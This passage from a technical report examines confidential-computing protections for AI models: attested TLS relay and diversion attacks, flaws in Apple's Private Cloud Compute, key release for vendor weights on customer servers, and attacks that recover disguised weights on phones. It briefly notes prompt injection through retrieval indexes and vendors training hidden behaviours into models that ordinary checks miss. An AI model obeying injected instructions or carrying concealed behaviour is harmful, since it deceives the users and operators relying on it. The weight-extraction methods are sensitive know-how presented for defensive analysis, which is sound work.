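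Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (September 2026) announced persistent memory that follows users across their devices. Stored memory needs protection for as long as it exists, whereas Apple's stateless rule leaves nothing on a server for a later intruder to find.

According to Miller, OpenAI published a white paper on private inference and then said in November 2026 that it was testing the technology. Outsiders can't compare its hardware, routing or audits with those of the other three until it releases a service.

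### The diversion attack on attested TLS

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, normally uses a certificate to confirm that a user has reached the right server. Attested TLS adds an attestation to the connection. Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, told an IETF meeting in July 2026 that all the commercial implementations in a study of attested TLS were vulnerable (Sardar, 2026).

Attestation proves which code is running on a genuine chip, but doesn't necessarily prove whose machine the chip is in. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a diversion attack that exploits this by silently redirecting a user's connection to another machine. If the other machine's TEE is sound, redirection does little harm, because the same approved code handles the prompt. But an attacker who has stolen one server's attestation key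 through physical access can use it to forge attestation for their own machine, as in the TEE.fail attack. If the service doesn't check who owns its servers, the attacker can then redirect a user's connection to that machine. The forged attestation has a valid signature and a measurement that matches the public log, so the app encrypts the user's messages for the attacker's machine.

An attacker can take the key from any chip of the right type, including one in a second-hand server. The key exposes everyone whose connection the attacker can redirect, whereas one compromised PCC server would receive only a small, random share of requests.

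The attacker still needs a way to redirect the traffic. Meta says that doing this in Private Processing would require defeating the anonymous routing and obtaining a private key held by Meta's gateway. That should stop most outsiders, but an insider at Meta might be able to get the key, and Meta's threat model covers malicious insiders.

News reports often confused diversion with relaying, a separate attack. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) connects the published vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, to relaying. In a relay attack, the attacker attaches a genuine server's attestation to their own connection with the user. The attacker must first extract the private key that the server uses for the TLS session, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-33697*.

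How hard it is to obtain the key depends on the threat model. *TEE Anchor* (2026) assumes that only a physical attack could leak it, while Sardar and colleagues say the attack works without physical access. The break-in at NEAR AI, in which an outsider ran code inside a TEE, supports Sardar and colleagues' view.

Relaying works because of the order in which TLS creates its keys. During the handshake that sets up the connection, the two sides first agree on a shared secret. From this they derive a key for the rest of the handshake, then a key for the data. The vulnerable systems produce their attestation during the handshake, before they start using the data key.

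Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol, to test seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection. Three tied it to the shared secret, and four didn't tie it to any key. The researchers' own design tied it to the handshake key, but no design they tested tied it to the key that encrypts the data.

They list Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, two Privasys software libraries and a sample implementation that its maintainers archived in July as affected. Their timeline includes acknowledgements from Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys, but none from Meta. PCC and Private AI Compute aren't on the list, but that doesn't prove they are immune.

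CVE-2026-33697 has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with lower scores for other attacks and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is misleading because the scores partly reflect what each vendor agrees to count as a vulnerability. TEE.fail, for example, has no score because it is a physical attack.

### Fixing the connection and identifying the machine

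Sardar and colleagues recommend preventing relay attacks by producing the attestation after the handshake. In these attacks, the attacker shares one data key, K₁, with the user and another, K₂, with the genuine server. In simplified form, the server's hardware would sign a hash of its key, H(K₂). The user's app would compare this with H(K₁), find that they differ, and close the connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a way to attest each session without changing existing applications or certificates.

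Meta doesn't appear to have made this change. Its October white paper describes an attestation, produced during the handshake, that covers the server's public key and a random number from the client. Sardar and colleagues found that a similar combination was vulnerable.

Preventing diversion requires proof of who owns the machine. TEE Anchor adds an organisation's endorsement to the hardware's attestation, so a client can reject a stranger's server even if its chip is genuine. Apple has done something similar since PCC's launch by issuing a certificate for each server it inspects. Meta's white paper now lists authorised host identities among the contents of Meta's public log, which appears to address the gap that Trail of Bits found.

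A service needs to attest after the handshake to guard against an attacker who relays an attestation from an approved machine. It also needs a list of approved machines to guard against someone who signs false statements with a stolen hardware key. If the stolen key comes from a machine on the list, neither protection is enough until the service revokes the key.

### What users still have to trust

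Every check depends on trusting the chip makers. If a maker put a backdoor in its security processor or signed a false certificate, a phone could accept a server it should reject. Meta explicitly excludes collusion with its hardware vendors from its threat model. On its own servers, Apple is both the chip maker and the operator, so the phone can't use another company's chip to confirm what Apple's chip reports.

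The phone's software matters just as much, because it performs the checks. A malicious iOS update could skip them, or copy a prompt before encrypting it. The WhatsApp app has AMD's root key, the minimum firmware versions and the log's signing key built in, so Meta could change them in an update. WhatsApp users can export a report showing which servers handled their data and each server's attestation, but the feature is off by default.

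This dependence is less of an objection to PCC because users already trust Apple's operating system with the messages and photos on their iPhones before they send anything to the cloud. PCC's benefit is that users don't also have to trust every administrator with access to the servers.

Finally, users depend on outsiders to find flaws in the published code. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one such flaw, which the researcher Drinor received $150,000 for finding. darwin-init, the program that sets up a PCC server when it starts, unpacked certain archives without checking the file paths inside them, so an attacker could use a malicious archive to write files anywhere on the data volume with full administrator rights. Drinor used this to redirect the server's telemetry, including data from its inference software, to an outside machine.

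An attacker would have needed to supply the server's configuration, so they would probably have been an insider or someone who had broken into Apple's systems. Two safeguards might have stopped the attack, but the validation function was empty in the published source code and the hash check was optional. Drinor found the flaw in Apple's virtual research environment, which runs the real PCC software on a researcher's Mac. A phone that checked the public log could only have confirmed that a server was running Apple's approved software, which contained the flaw.

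Apple also commissions quarterly audits of how it sets up and protects PCC servers. The auditor examines procedures and controls rather than searching the code for errors, and gives no assurance about Apple's AI services.

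## Proprietary models on servers the customer owns

Apple built Private Cloud Compute to protect users' data from the people who run its servers. When a company or government agency runs a vendor's secret model on its own machines, the data stays on those machines, and it is the vendor's weights that need protection from the customer. The customer controls the operating system (access level 3) and has physical access to the hardware (level 4).

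The vendor doesn't trust the customer with the weights, and the customer doesn't trust the vendor with its data. Both have to trust the chip makers and the key authority, which decides when to release the key to the weights. NVIDIA published a reference architecture for this arrangement in 2026. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers the secrecy of the weights, their keys and the TEE's memory. It excludes physical attacks, side channels, denial of service, flaws in the inference code and a malicious software image from the vendor. These exclusions leave each side exposed to the other, because the customer can open the server and the vendor writes the software that reads the customer's data.

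### Two secrets on one server

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the protection of user data and the protection of weights as separate goals. A system can pursue either or both. Their three parties (model owner, data owner and service provider) become two when a hospital runs a vendor's model on its own servers, since the hospital is both data owner and service provider. It has four options:

| What the TEE protects | What the hospital does | What trust remains |
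|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Loads readable weights on an ordinary server | The vendor trusts the hospital with the weights |
| Weights | Decrypts prompts at its own gateway and passes them to the TEE | Patients trust the hospital's administrators |
| Patient data | Encrypts prompts for the TEE but stores readable weights | The vendor trusts the hospital with the weights |
| Both | Encrypts prompts for the TEE and stores only encrypted weights | Each side trusts the software in the TEE |

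NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the architecture presents running proprietary models on customer-owned servers as an alternative to both APIs, which protect the model's weights, and open-weight models on the customer's machine, which protect the customer's data.

The first general release came out in May 2026 and supports H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*. Customers can experiment for free but need a licence for production use. They can't use MIG or otherwise divide a GPU in confidential mode. Red Hat's version of the design is still a technology preview.

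### From an encrypted file to a running model

The vendor encrypts the weights W with a data key K. In the arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call envelope encryption, it then encrypts K with a second key, M, which never leaves the key service:

stored file = E(K, W), wrapped key = E(M, K).

The hospital can hold both items on its own disks without being able to read the weights. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design together give this sequence for starting the model:

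1. The hospital's platform team starts the vendor's signed software image in a CVM, with the GPU in confidential mode.
2. The CVM sends a verifier its attestation evidence, which covers the processor, GPU, image and settings, along with a new public key.
3. The verifier compares the evidence with a list of approved values. It rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features, revoked certificates and old evidence.
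4. The key service recovers K from the wrapped key, encrypts it with the CVM's public key and sends it.
5. The CVM decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts accepting prompts.

Suppose a hospital administrator wants to copy the weights. If they changed the image so that it writes the decrypted weights to disk, its hash would change and the verifier would reject it. They could intercept the reply in step 4, but only the CVM can decrypt it. They could replay evidence from an earlier start of the unmodified image, but it would contain the wrong random number.

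The list of approved values is a better target. In NVIDIA's container version, the customer's platform team helps register those values. A customer who could add a modified image to the list would receive the key, so the vendor has to control the final approval.

| Step | Who controls it | Who is protected from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the weights and sign the image | Vendor | Vendor from anyone who copies the files, including the hospital |
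| Start the CVM | Hospital | Nobody yet, as the weights are still encrypted |
| Check the evidence | Key authority | Vendor from an administrator who alters the software or settings |
| Release the key | Key authority, under the vendor's policy | Vendor from the hospital |
| Decrypt the weights in the TEE | Vendor's image | Vendor from the hospital's administrators |
| Accept prompts and return answers | Hospital, through its gateway and network rules | Hospital from the vendor, if the image doesn't leak data |
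| Keep logs | Vendor chooses what the image emits, hospital what to collect | Each from the other, in part |
| Withdraw the key | Vendor | Vendor from the hospital |

All of this can fail against a hospital that attaches an interposer to the memory, since it has both the software control and the physical access that DDRop requires. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite, defines five levels of security. For the top two, intended for models whose theft would be dangerous, RAND calls for a TEE with protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from the threat models for their CVMs, so by that standard vendors shouldn't put these models on customers' servers. The arrangement is easier to defend for a model whose theft would only cost money, because the customer is a known organisation under contract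 and the vendor can sue it.

### Who runs the key authority

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service. A cloud company's built-in service is convenient, but anyone who takes over the vendor's cloud account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights. A service on the vendor's own machine avoids this, but the vendor must build it securely and check attestations correctly. A service inside the TEE keeps the key within the protected area from the moment it is created. RAND's top two levels effectively require this last option, which is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage.

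In the virtual-machine version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the vendor loads its keys and release policy into a key-management system on the customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against relying on software policies alone when another party controls the key service, because that party could bypass the policies. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and performs operations with them, would make bypassing them much harder. The vendor would still need to be the only party able to change the module's policy.

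A third company can also run the key authority. NVIDIA's example is Fortanix, which offers both hosted and on-site versions of its services. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* for virtual machines, the vendor controls the policy for the model's key, and the customer controls the infrastructure and the availability policy. Fortanix's *Create and Run AMD SEV-SNP Application* shows how this works in practice:

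1. The vendor opens its own account in Fortanix's key service, which is isolated from the hospital's account, and creates the key there.
2. The hospital downloads a certificate from its account in Fortanix's attestation manager and sends it to the vendor.
3. The vendor tells the key service to accept clients whose credentials trace back to that certificate.
4. When the model starts, the attestation manager checks the CVM and issues it a credential, which the CVM uses to decrypt the weights.

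The vendor owns the key, but a certificate from the hospital's account determines who can use it. If Fortanix hosts the attestation manager, the hospital can't simply sign a credential for an unapproved program. If the hospital runs the manager on-site, the vendor also appears to depend on that software to enforce this restriction against the hospital's own administrator.

NVIDIA's threat model excludes a compromised key-release administrator, so the choice of key authority is perhaps the most important decision. Key management is also among the less finished parts of the arrangement. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* notes that the general release doesn't cover external key management or backup copies of the key-release service, so each operator has to arrange these.

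### Logs, emergencies and withdrawn keys

The hospital needs to know whether the service is healthy, and the vendor needs to know who has obtained its key. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* recommends turning off prompt and response logging by default. Records of attestation and key release go to the customer's security-monitoring system. They include the image's hash, the policy version, the decision and the time, but not keys, customer data or confidential model names. If the vendor also runs the key service, it has its own record of each release, but if everything is on-site, it has to rely on logs the customer could delete.

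In an emergency, the hospital's staff can restart or replace the service, but they don't get the key or a way into the CVM. If they change a measured component to fix a fault, the key authority stops releasing the key until someone reviews and approves the new measurement. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires new reference values even for a routine firmware or driver update.

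The vendor can withdraw access by disabling the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test for this, in which decryption must fail when the server boots or the service starts. But a running server has already decrypted the weights, so disabling the key may have no effect until the next restart, unless the vendor's software also checks for permission while it runs.

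Revocation has to cover old software too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attacks, in which someone starts a retired image with a known flaw, lets it pass attestation and exploits the flaw to reach the decrypted weights. A customer with its own servers can easily keep a copy of every image it has received. If one contained a flaw like the one in NEAR AI's proxy, the vendor would have to remove that image's measurement from the key-release policy as well as update the current version.

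The customer can also keep the encrypted weights after the key is withdrawn, and anyone who obtained the key years later could decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend not using one key for too many copies of a model, which limits the damage from a single theft.

### Checking the parts as well as the machine

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, published in September 2026, covers servers in places such as factories, hospitals and shops. It advises organisations to check two things before they release weights, keys or data. The first is whether the machine and its running software are in an approved state, which they can check through attestation. The second is whether the parts loaded into that software came from a trusted source, which they can check through provenance, a record of where a file came from, how it was built and what went into it.

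For example, a hospital's server could pass attestation and then load a tampered index of medical guidelines, which the model would use in its answers. A genuine index also gives little assurance if the server's firmware is compromised. Microsoft wants the verifier to check both the server and what it loads, including the weights, tool descriptions, agent instructions and retrieval indexes. The computer that built each part should also supply evidence about its own state.

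This goes further than checking a signature, which shows who signed a file but not whether malware was running on the machine that produced it. It still can't show that the contents are safe for a model to read, because an index with perfect provenance may contain a document with hidden instructions. Microsoft therefore recommends putting a separate program with fixed rules between the model and anything it can act on. If the model proposed changing a patient's dose, the program would check that the action is allowed, and a person would approve it. That protects the customer from the model's mistakes and from prompt injection, which neither a TEE nor a key-release policy can prevent.

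Microsoft also treats the release of a key as a renewable lease. The server has to keep supplying fresh evidence, and its access expires when the evidence no longer matches the approved state. A running server no longer needs its key, so the lease restricts it only if the software in the TEE erases the weights or stops answering when the lease ends. The software must do this itself because the vendor can't remotely delete the weights from a customer's machine.

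### Thirty days without a connection

A disconnected site can't receive live updates or revocations, so Microsoft advises it to verify and enforce its policies locally. Suppose an island hospital runs a vendor's model on its own servers, and a storm cuts its internet connection for 30 days just after the servers renew their lease.

If the outage lasts D days and the lease lasts L days, then, as long as nobody restarts the server,

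days without the model = max(0, D − L)

days the model runs beyond the vendor's control = min(D, L).

The two always add up to D. Each extra day of service during the outage is a day when the vendor can't withdraw access.

| Length of lease | Days without the model | Days beyond the vendor's control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 29 | 1 |
| 7 days | 23 | 7 |
| 14 days | 16 | 14 |
| 45 days | 0 | 30 |

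With a 45-day lease, the model runs normally at first. On day 6, the vendor finds a serious flaw in its image and removes the image from the approved list. The hospital's server doesn't receive the updated list, so it keeps running the flawed version. An employee who learned of the flaw by satellite phone would have more than three weeks to try to extract the weights.

On day 10, a power cut restarts the server and erases the key from its memory. If the key service is at the vendor's office, the model stays off until day 30, however long the lease is. NVIDIA's tests require the server to "fail closed" here, which means it must refuse to run the model. A key service that exists only in a TEE's memory would also be lost in the power cut.

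An on-site key service with permanent storage could release the key again after a restart, but it needs the certificates, reference values and revocation data used to judge the attestation evidence. NVIDIA calls these attestation collateral and advises disconnected sites to store them in advance. If the stored collateral expires on day 14, a restart on day 20 would fail.

The on-site version of a product may still depend on outside services. Fortanix's on-site attestation manager contacts AMD's certificate service at a fixed address, and by default it uses NVIDIA's online verifier. That verifier, described in NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*, also checks online whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. A local verifier can keep working on the island, but it might accept a certificate that NVIDIA or AMD revoked on day 3.

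Firmware updates cause a different problem. On day 15, a technician arrives by boat with a fix for the server. Installing it changes the measurements, so after the restart the key service won't release the key unless the vendor has already approved the new firmware. Without that approval, the hospital has to choose between running firmware with known vulnerabilities and losing the model for two weeks. The vendor could avoid this by sending a signed policy update on the same portable drive, if the on-site key service can verify the signature and reject older policies.

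The hospital might also try to extend its lease by turning back the clock or restoring an old backup of the key service. Some processors give a CVM a protected count of elapsed time, but after a restart the CVM still needs an outside source for the date. A hardware security module with its own clock and a counter that can't go backwards would help.

When the connection returns, the server should fetch the latest revocation data, produce fresh evidence and send the vendor its key-release records. It would then stop using the image that the vendor withdrew on day 6.

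A vendor with valuable weights will probably want a short lease, while a hospital that uses the model in urgent care will want one longer than any likely outage. Microsoft advises deferring or rechecking risky operations when the hardware can't provide acceptable evidence. To follow that advice, a hospital needs a way to treat patients without the model.

### When the customer distrusts the vendor

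NVIDIA's threat model trusts the vendor to define the approved software, even though that software reads every prompt. The customer can use network rules to block most routes out of the server, but a malicious software image could still hide patient data in its encrypted messages to the vendor's key service.

The two designs differ on how much of the software the customer should see. NVIDIA says the parties don't normally need unrestricted access to each other's source code, though high-assurance deployments may require a review or reproducible builds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to read the source code of the program in the TEE and reproduce its build. They also recommend a general-purpose loader that contains none of the vendor's secrets, so the vendor loses little by publishing it. Their approach is clearly safer for patient records, because attesting to an image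 that only the vendor has examined mostly protects the vendor.

Publishing the loader doesn't reveal how the model will behave. The weights are still secret, so a customer can test for unwanted behaviour but can't inspect the weights independently. This kind of distrust reached court in 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute based on the court's opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 3 March, he formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Department ordered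 the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the decision under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that integrating Claude into its systems created a risk covered by the law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Judge Henderson dissented.

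Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the Secretary skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warns that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

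In August, a federal court in California had ruled differently on a parallel designation under another law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the court found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic says the two rulings conflict. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

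The Department's concern has a technical basis. A vendor can train a behaviour into a model, and the altered models at Prime Intellect and in Eclypsium's tests showed that ordinary checks can easily miss it. But every vendor of a proprietary model has this ability, and having it doesn't establish how Anthropic would use it. Anthropic's point about motive rests on this distinction between ability and intent.

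Running the model on the customer's own attested servers would remove only some of that influence:

| How a vendor could influence the model | Effect of running it on the customer's own attested servers |
|---|---|
| Train in a behaviour before delivery | None; the customer can only test for it |
| Replace the model later | The customer can refuse the update and keep the version it tested |
| Read or alter prompts through its software | Network rules and code review reduce the risk |
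| Withdraw the key | None; the model stops at the next restart or when the lease ends |

In the last row, the vendor's protection conflicts with the customer's. A shorter lease lets the vendor stop a thief sooner, but it also lets the vendor switch off a customer sooner during a dispute. NVIDIA assigns key policy to the vendor and availability to the customer, but a vendor that can withdraw the key also controls availability. The parties could give the key to an independent authority and agree in advance when that authority may refuse to release it. The customer would then be less exposed if the vendor changed its mind, but the vendor would have to trust another organisation with the key to its weights.

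## Protecting a model on its user's phone

When a model runs on a phone, the prompt can stay there, so the user no longer has to trust a provider with it. The model owner, usually an app developer or the phone's maker, now has to protect the model from the user. The user owns and physically holds the device (access level 4), and can often take control of its operating system (level 3). Unlike the hospital running a vendor's model on its servers, the phone user is one of millions of customers the vendor has never met.

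The defences below are meant to keep the weights secret. They trust the phone's chips and the software in its TEE, but not its operating system. They mostly do not protect against side channels or physical attacks on the TEE, and they do little to protect the user.

### Models that anyone can copy

For years, many app developers didn't protect their models. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 popular Android apps from US and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran a model on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored it unencrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app could read the weights. They identified encrypted files by their entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look. Encrypted files scored close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, compared with typically 3.5 to 7.5 for unencrypted models.

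Encryption often gave little protection. An app has to decrypt its model before running it, and the phone's owner can then copy it from memory. Using simple tools, the researchers extracted models from 66% of the encrypted apps they tested, including some whose developers had encrypted the files several times. Just 18 of the extracted models were used in 347 apps, since many developers license the same model from a supplier.

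The newest measurement covers Apple's own models, which come with its operating systems and do jobs such as filtering text messages. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, gathered 1,137 model files and bundles from six system images and two devices, and found readable weights in 368 of them. Their test for raw weight files was generous, and a stricter one lowered the count of such files from 281 to 238. They also converted 155 compiled models, whose format has no public decompiler, into versions that run in Apple's standard developer tools.

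Much of this required no attack on a phone, because Apple's system images are public. The two studies covered different kinds of models, so they don't show whether protection has improved since 2020. Apple may not regard these small models as secret. It declined three reports from the researchers because it didn't consider the issues to cross a security boundary, but those reports were about a crash and leaked internal labels and file paths, not the readable weights.

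### Running the whole model in TrustZone

TrustZone is a TEE built into the Arm processors that most phones use. It divides the phone into a normal world, which runs Android or another full operating system, and a secure world, which runs its own small operating system. The hardware stops software in the normal world from reading the secure world's memory. The phone can therefore store a model in encrypted form, and only the secure world can use the key.

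*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) runs an entire language model in the phone's secure world. The assumed attacker controls the normal operating system, every app, the phone's peripherals and other programs in the secure world. The trusted computing base consists of the secure world's operating system, the inference program, a small driver for the phone's AI accelerator, and the hardware with its secure monitor. The main difficulties were finding enough memory and sharing the accelerator.

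Llama 3 with 8 billion weights takes up about 8 GB of memory at one byte per weight, and phones have at most 24 GB. Reserving that much permanently would leave other apps short of memory. Allocating it for each request is slow because TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous blocks of memory, so the phone must first move other apps' data to make room. A simple implementation of this approach added 11.6 seconds before the first token. Setting up the program took 2.3 seconds, moving data took up to 4.2 seconds, and decrypting the weights took 0.9 seconds. Reading the weights from storage took most of the rest.

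TZ-LLM hides much of this delay by loading later layers while earlier ones are running. A language model always uses its layers in the same order, so the program knows what it will need next:

1. The normal operating system frees the next stretch of memory and reads that layer's encrypted weights into it.
2. The secure world checks that the new stretch adjoins the previous one, then closes it to the normal world.
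3. The inference program decrypts the weights.
4. The layer runs while the phone prepares the next one.

After the answer, the program releases the last layers first. The remaining memory stays unbroken and holds the early layers, which the next request needs first. With some early layers already loaded, the time to the first token can't be shorter than

max(t_storage, t_CPU, t_model),

where t_storage is the time spent reading weights, t_CPU is all the work on the main processor, and t_model is the model's own computation. TZ-LLM came within about 10% of that limit in tests.

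The accelerator, a neural processing unit (NPU), usually belongs to the normal world, where apps use it for tasks such as sorting photos. The test device took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt without the NPU, and using it made this step 12.5 times faster. But adding the NPU's driver to the trusted computing base (TCB) would greatly enlarge it, because the driver and the code it depends on exceed 60,000 lines. Switching between two full drivers also takes 32 ms each time.

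Wang and colleagues split the driver instead. The normal world keeps the part that schedules jobs and manages power, while a driver of about 1,000 lines in the secure world launches the protected jobs. Before each launch, the secure driver blocks the normal world from the NPU's controls, waits for any running job to finish, and only then gives the NPU access to the weights. If it granted access first, a malicious job already running on the NPU could copy the weights.

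| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first token | Speed of generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model, loaded for each request | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| Unprotected model already in memory, short chat prompts | 2.5–3.7 times as long | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| Unprotected model already in memory, longer prompts | 8.1–21.2% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| Simple TrustZone version without the NPU | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |

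The first row is the fair comparison for an occasional task, but an assistant that people use all day would probably stay in memory. TZ-LLM could also keep its weights loaded, which would leave less memory for other apps. The tests ran on an Orange Pi, a small computer board with 16 GB of memory and a fast solid-state drive, so results on a phone could differ. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, gain less because TZ-LLM loads all the weights.

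TZ-LLM also needs changes to the secure world's operating system and the normal world's kernel, which a phone maker could make but an ordinary app developer couldn't. Another practical obstacle is that existing AI programs need extensive rewriting to run in the secure world. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by compiling the model to WebAssembly, a portable program format, and running it there on the main processor. It reports 6% extra inference latency for unaltered models, and a 22% overhead compared with a program rewritten by hand. The key comes from a secret burned into the chip, so the device can run the model offline.

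### Giving disguised work to the GPU

A second family of designs keeps only a small part of the work in the TEE and sends the heavy multiplications to the phone's ordinary GPU. Early versions ran a few layers in the TEE and left the rest readable. Later ones scramble all the weights and keep the means of unscrambling them in the TEE. These later versions hide the owner's weights from the user with the same masking arithmetic that Talaria used to hide prompts from a cloud provider.

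Suppose a layer multiplies an input a = (2, 1, 3) by a matrix W with rows (1, 3), (4, 2) and (2, 5). The correct result is

aW = 2·(1, 3) + 1·(4, 2) + 3·(2, 5) = (12, 23).

The vendor ships the rows in a secret order: third, first, second. A thief who copies the file gets a model that produces nonsense. Three rows have only six possible orders, but the corresponding matrix in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 rows. To use the shuffled matrix:

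1. The TEE picks random noise m = (3, 6, 12) and adds it to the input, which gives (5, 7, 15).
2. It puts these numbers in the secret order and sends (15, 5, 7) to the GPU.
3. The GPU multiplies them by the shuffled rows: 15·(2, 5) + 5·(1, 3) + 7·(4, 2) = (63, 104).
4. The TEE subtracts the effect of the noise, mW = (51, 81), which leaves (12, 23).

The noise is necessary because the phone's owner controls everything outside the TEE, including the inputs the TEE receives. Without noise, the owner could submit (1, 0, 0) and see which position the 1 ended up in. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so if the noise is uniformly random and fresh each time, every possible masked input is equally likely and the owner learns nothing from it.

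The last step is difficult because, to compute mW for fresh noise, the TEE has to do a multiplication as large as the one it gave to the GPU. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) found that fresh noise delayed Llama 3 8B's first token by 187 seconds on an Intel server, compared with 3.61 seconds when the TEE prepared its noise in advance.

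### How reused noise reveals the secret

To prepare noise in advance, the TEE stores K noise vectors n₁, …, n_K and the effect of each, nᵢW. For every input, it picks new random multipliers αᵢ and uses

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K, so that mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_K W).

With K = 10, the TEE needs about 0.7 MB per layer instead of 224 MB, but the noise is always a mixture of the same ten vectors, however random the multipliers are. Talaria's masks have a similar limitation.

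In the small example, suppose the TEE stores only n = (1, 2, 4) and multiplies it by a new number each time. The phone's owner can recover the secret order with three inputs:

- They submit (0, 0, 0) and see (8, 2, 4) on its way to the GPU. The noise therefore always appears in the ratio 4 : 1 : 2.
- They submit (1, 0, 0) and see (20, 6, 10). Noise alone would have been (20, 5, 10), so the extra 1 is in second place. The first row of W is stored second.
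- They submit (0, 1, 0) and see (12, 3, 7), where the extra 1 is in third place. The second row is stored third, and the remaining row must be first.

With more noise vectors, the attacker collects slightly more than K outputs for an all-zero input. From these they compute a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the noise. The filter

C = I − QQᵀ

turns any noise vector into zero. A single 1 in position k leaves the kth column of C, so the attacker can look up where it went.

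Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama 3 8B in about 6.2 minutes, using 14,346 inputs. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer of Llama 3.1 405B took about 101 minutes. The stolen copy of the 8B model scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the same as the original. It generated 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE.

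Their second attack defeated checks on the GPU's computations. In Soter and TSQP, two other partial-TEE designs, the TEE mixes test inputs with known answers into the real ones. These tests are also mixtures of a few fixed vectors. An attacker can identify them by collecting two batches of inputs and calculating what the batches have in common, then answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else. If a banking app relied on such a model to check that a live person was holding the phone, the phone's owner could change the result without detection.

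The evidence is stronger for some systems than others. The researchers ran both attacks on simulations, not on the original software. Soter and TSQP explicitly reuse a fixed set of test vectors. The attack on weights targeted a version of TransLinkGuard with precomputed noise, which the researchers argue the design would need for large language models. They say ShadowNet and SLIP follow the same general pattern, but they did not attack either.

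Storing more noise vectors only made the attack take proportionally longer, and using a random subset for each input didn't stop it. A TEE could reject suspicious inputs such as repeated zeros, but the flaw would remain. A trusted server could send noise for one-time use, but the phone would need a connection, which removes one of the main reasons for running a model locally.

Saini and colleagues attribute the choice between slow fresh noise and insecure reused noise to the limits of TEEs, listing only 16–64 MB of memory for TrustZone. TZ-LLM weakens that argument by expanding the secure area to hold a whole 8 GB model, so nothing needs to be disguised.

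Disguised weights can leak even when noise is not reused. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack on ArrowCloak, a scheme designed to resist an earlier attack on models fine-tuned from public ones. The paper reports that its attack needs neither the TEE's secrets nor any queries to the model.

### Whether the attack works on Amulet and MirageNet

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, scramble the whole model once and contact the TEE only twice per inference, to disguise the input and to recover the answer. They multiply each weight matrix by secret random matrices chosen so that neighbouring layers cancel:

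(P X Q₁)(Q₁⁻¹ W Q₂) = P(XW)Q₂.

The result is already disguised for the next layer. At the input, the TEE also subtracts a random matrix T. It draws a new P and T for every inference, so the noise doesn't come from a small fixed set, and the attack by Saini and colleagues does not apply as published.

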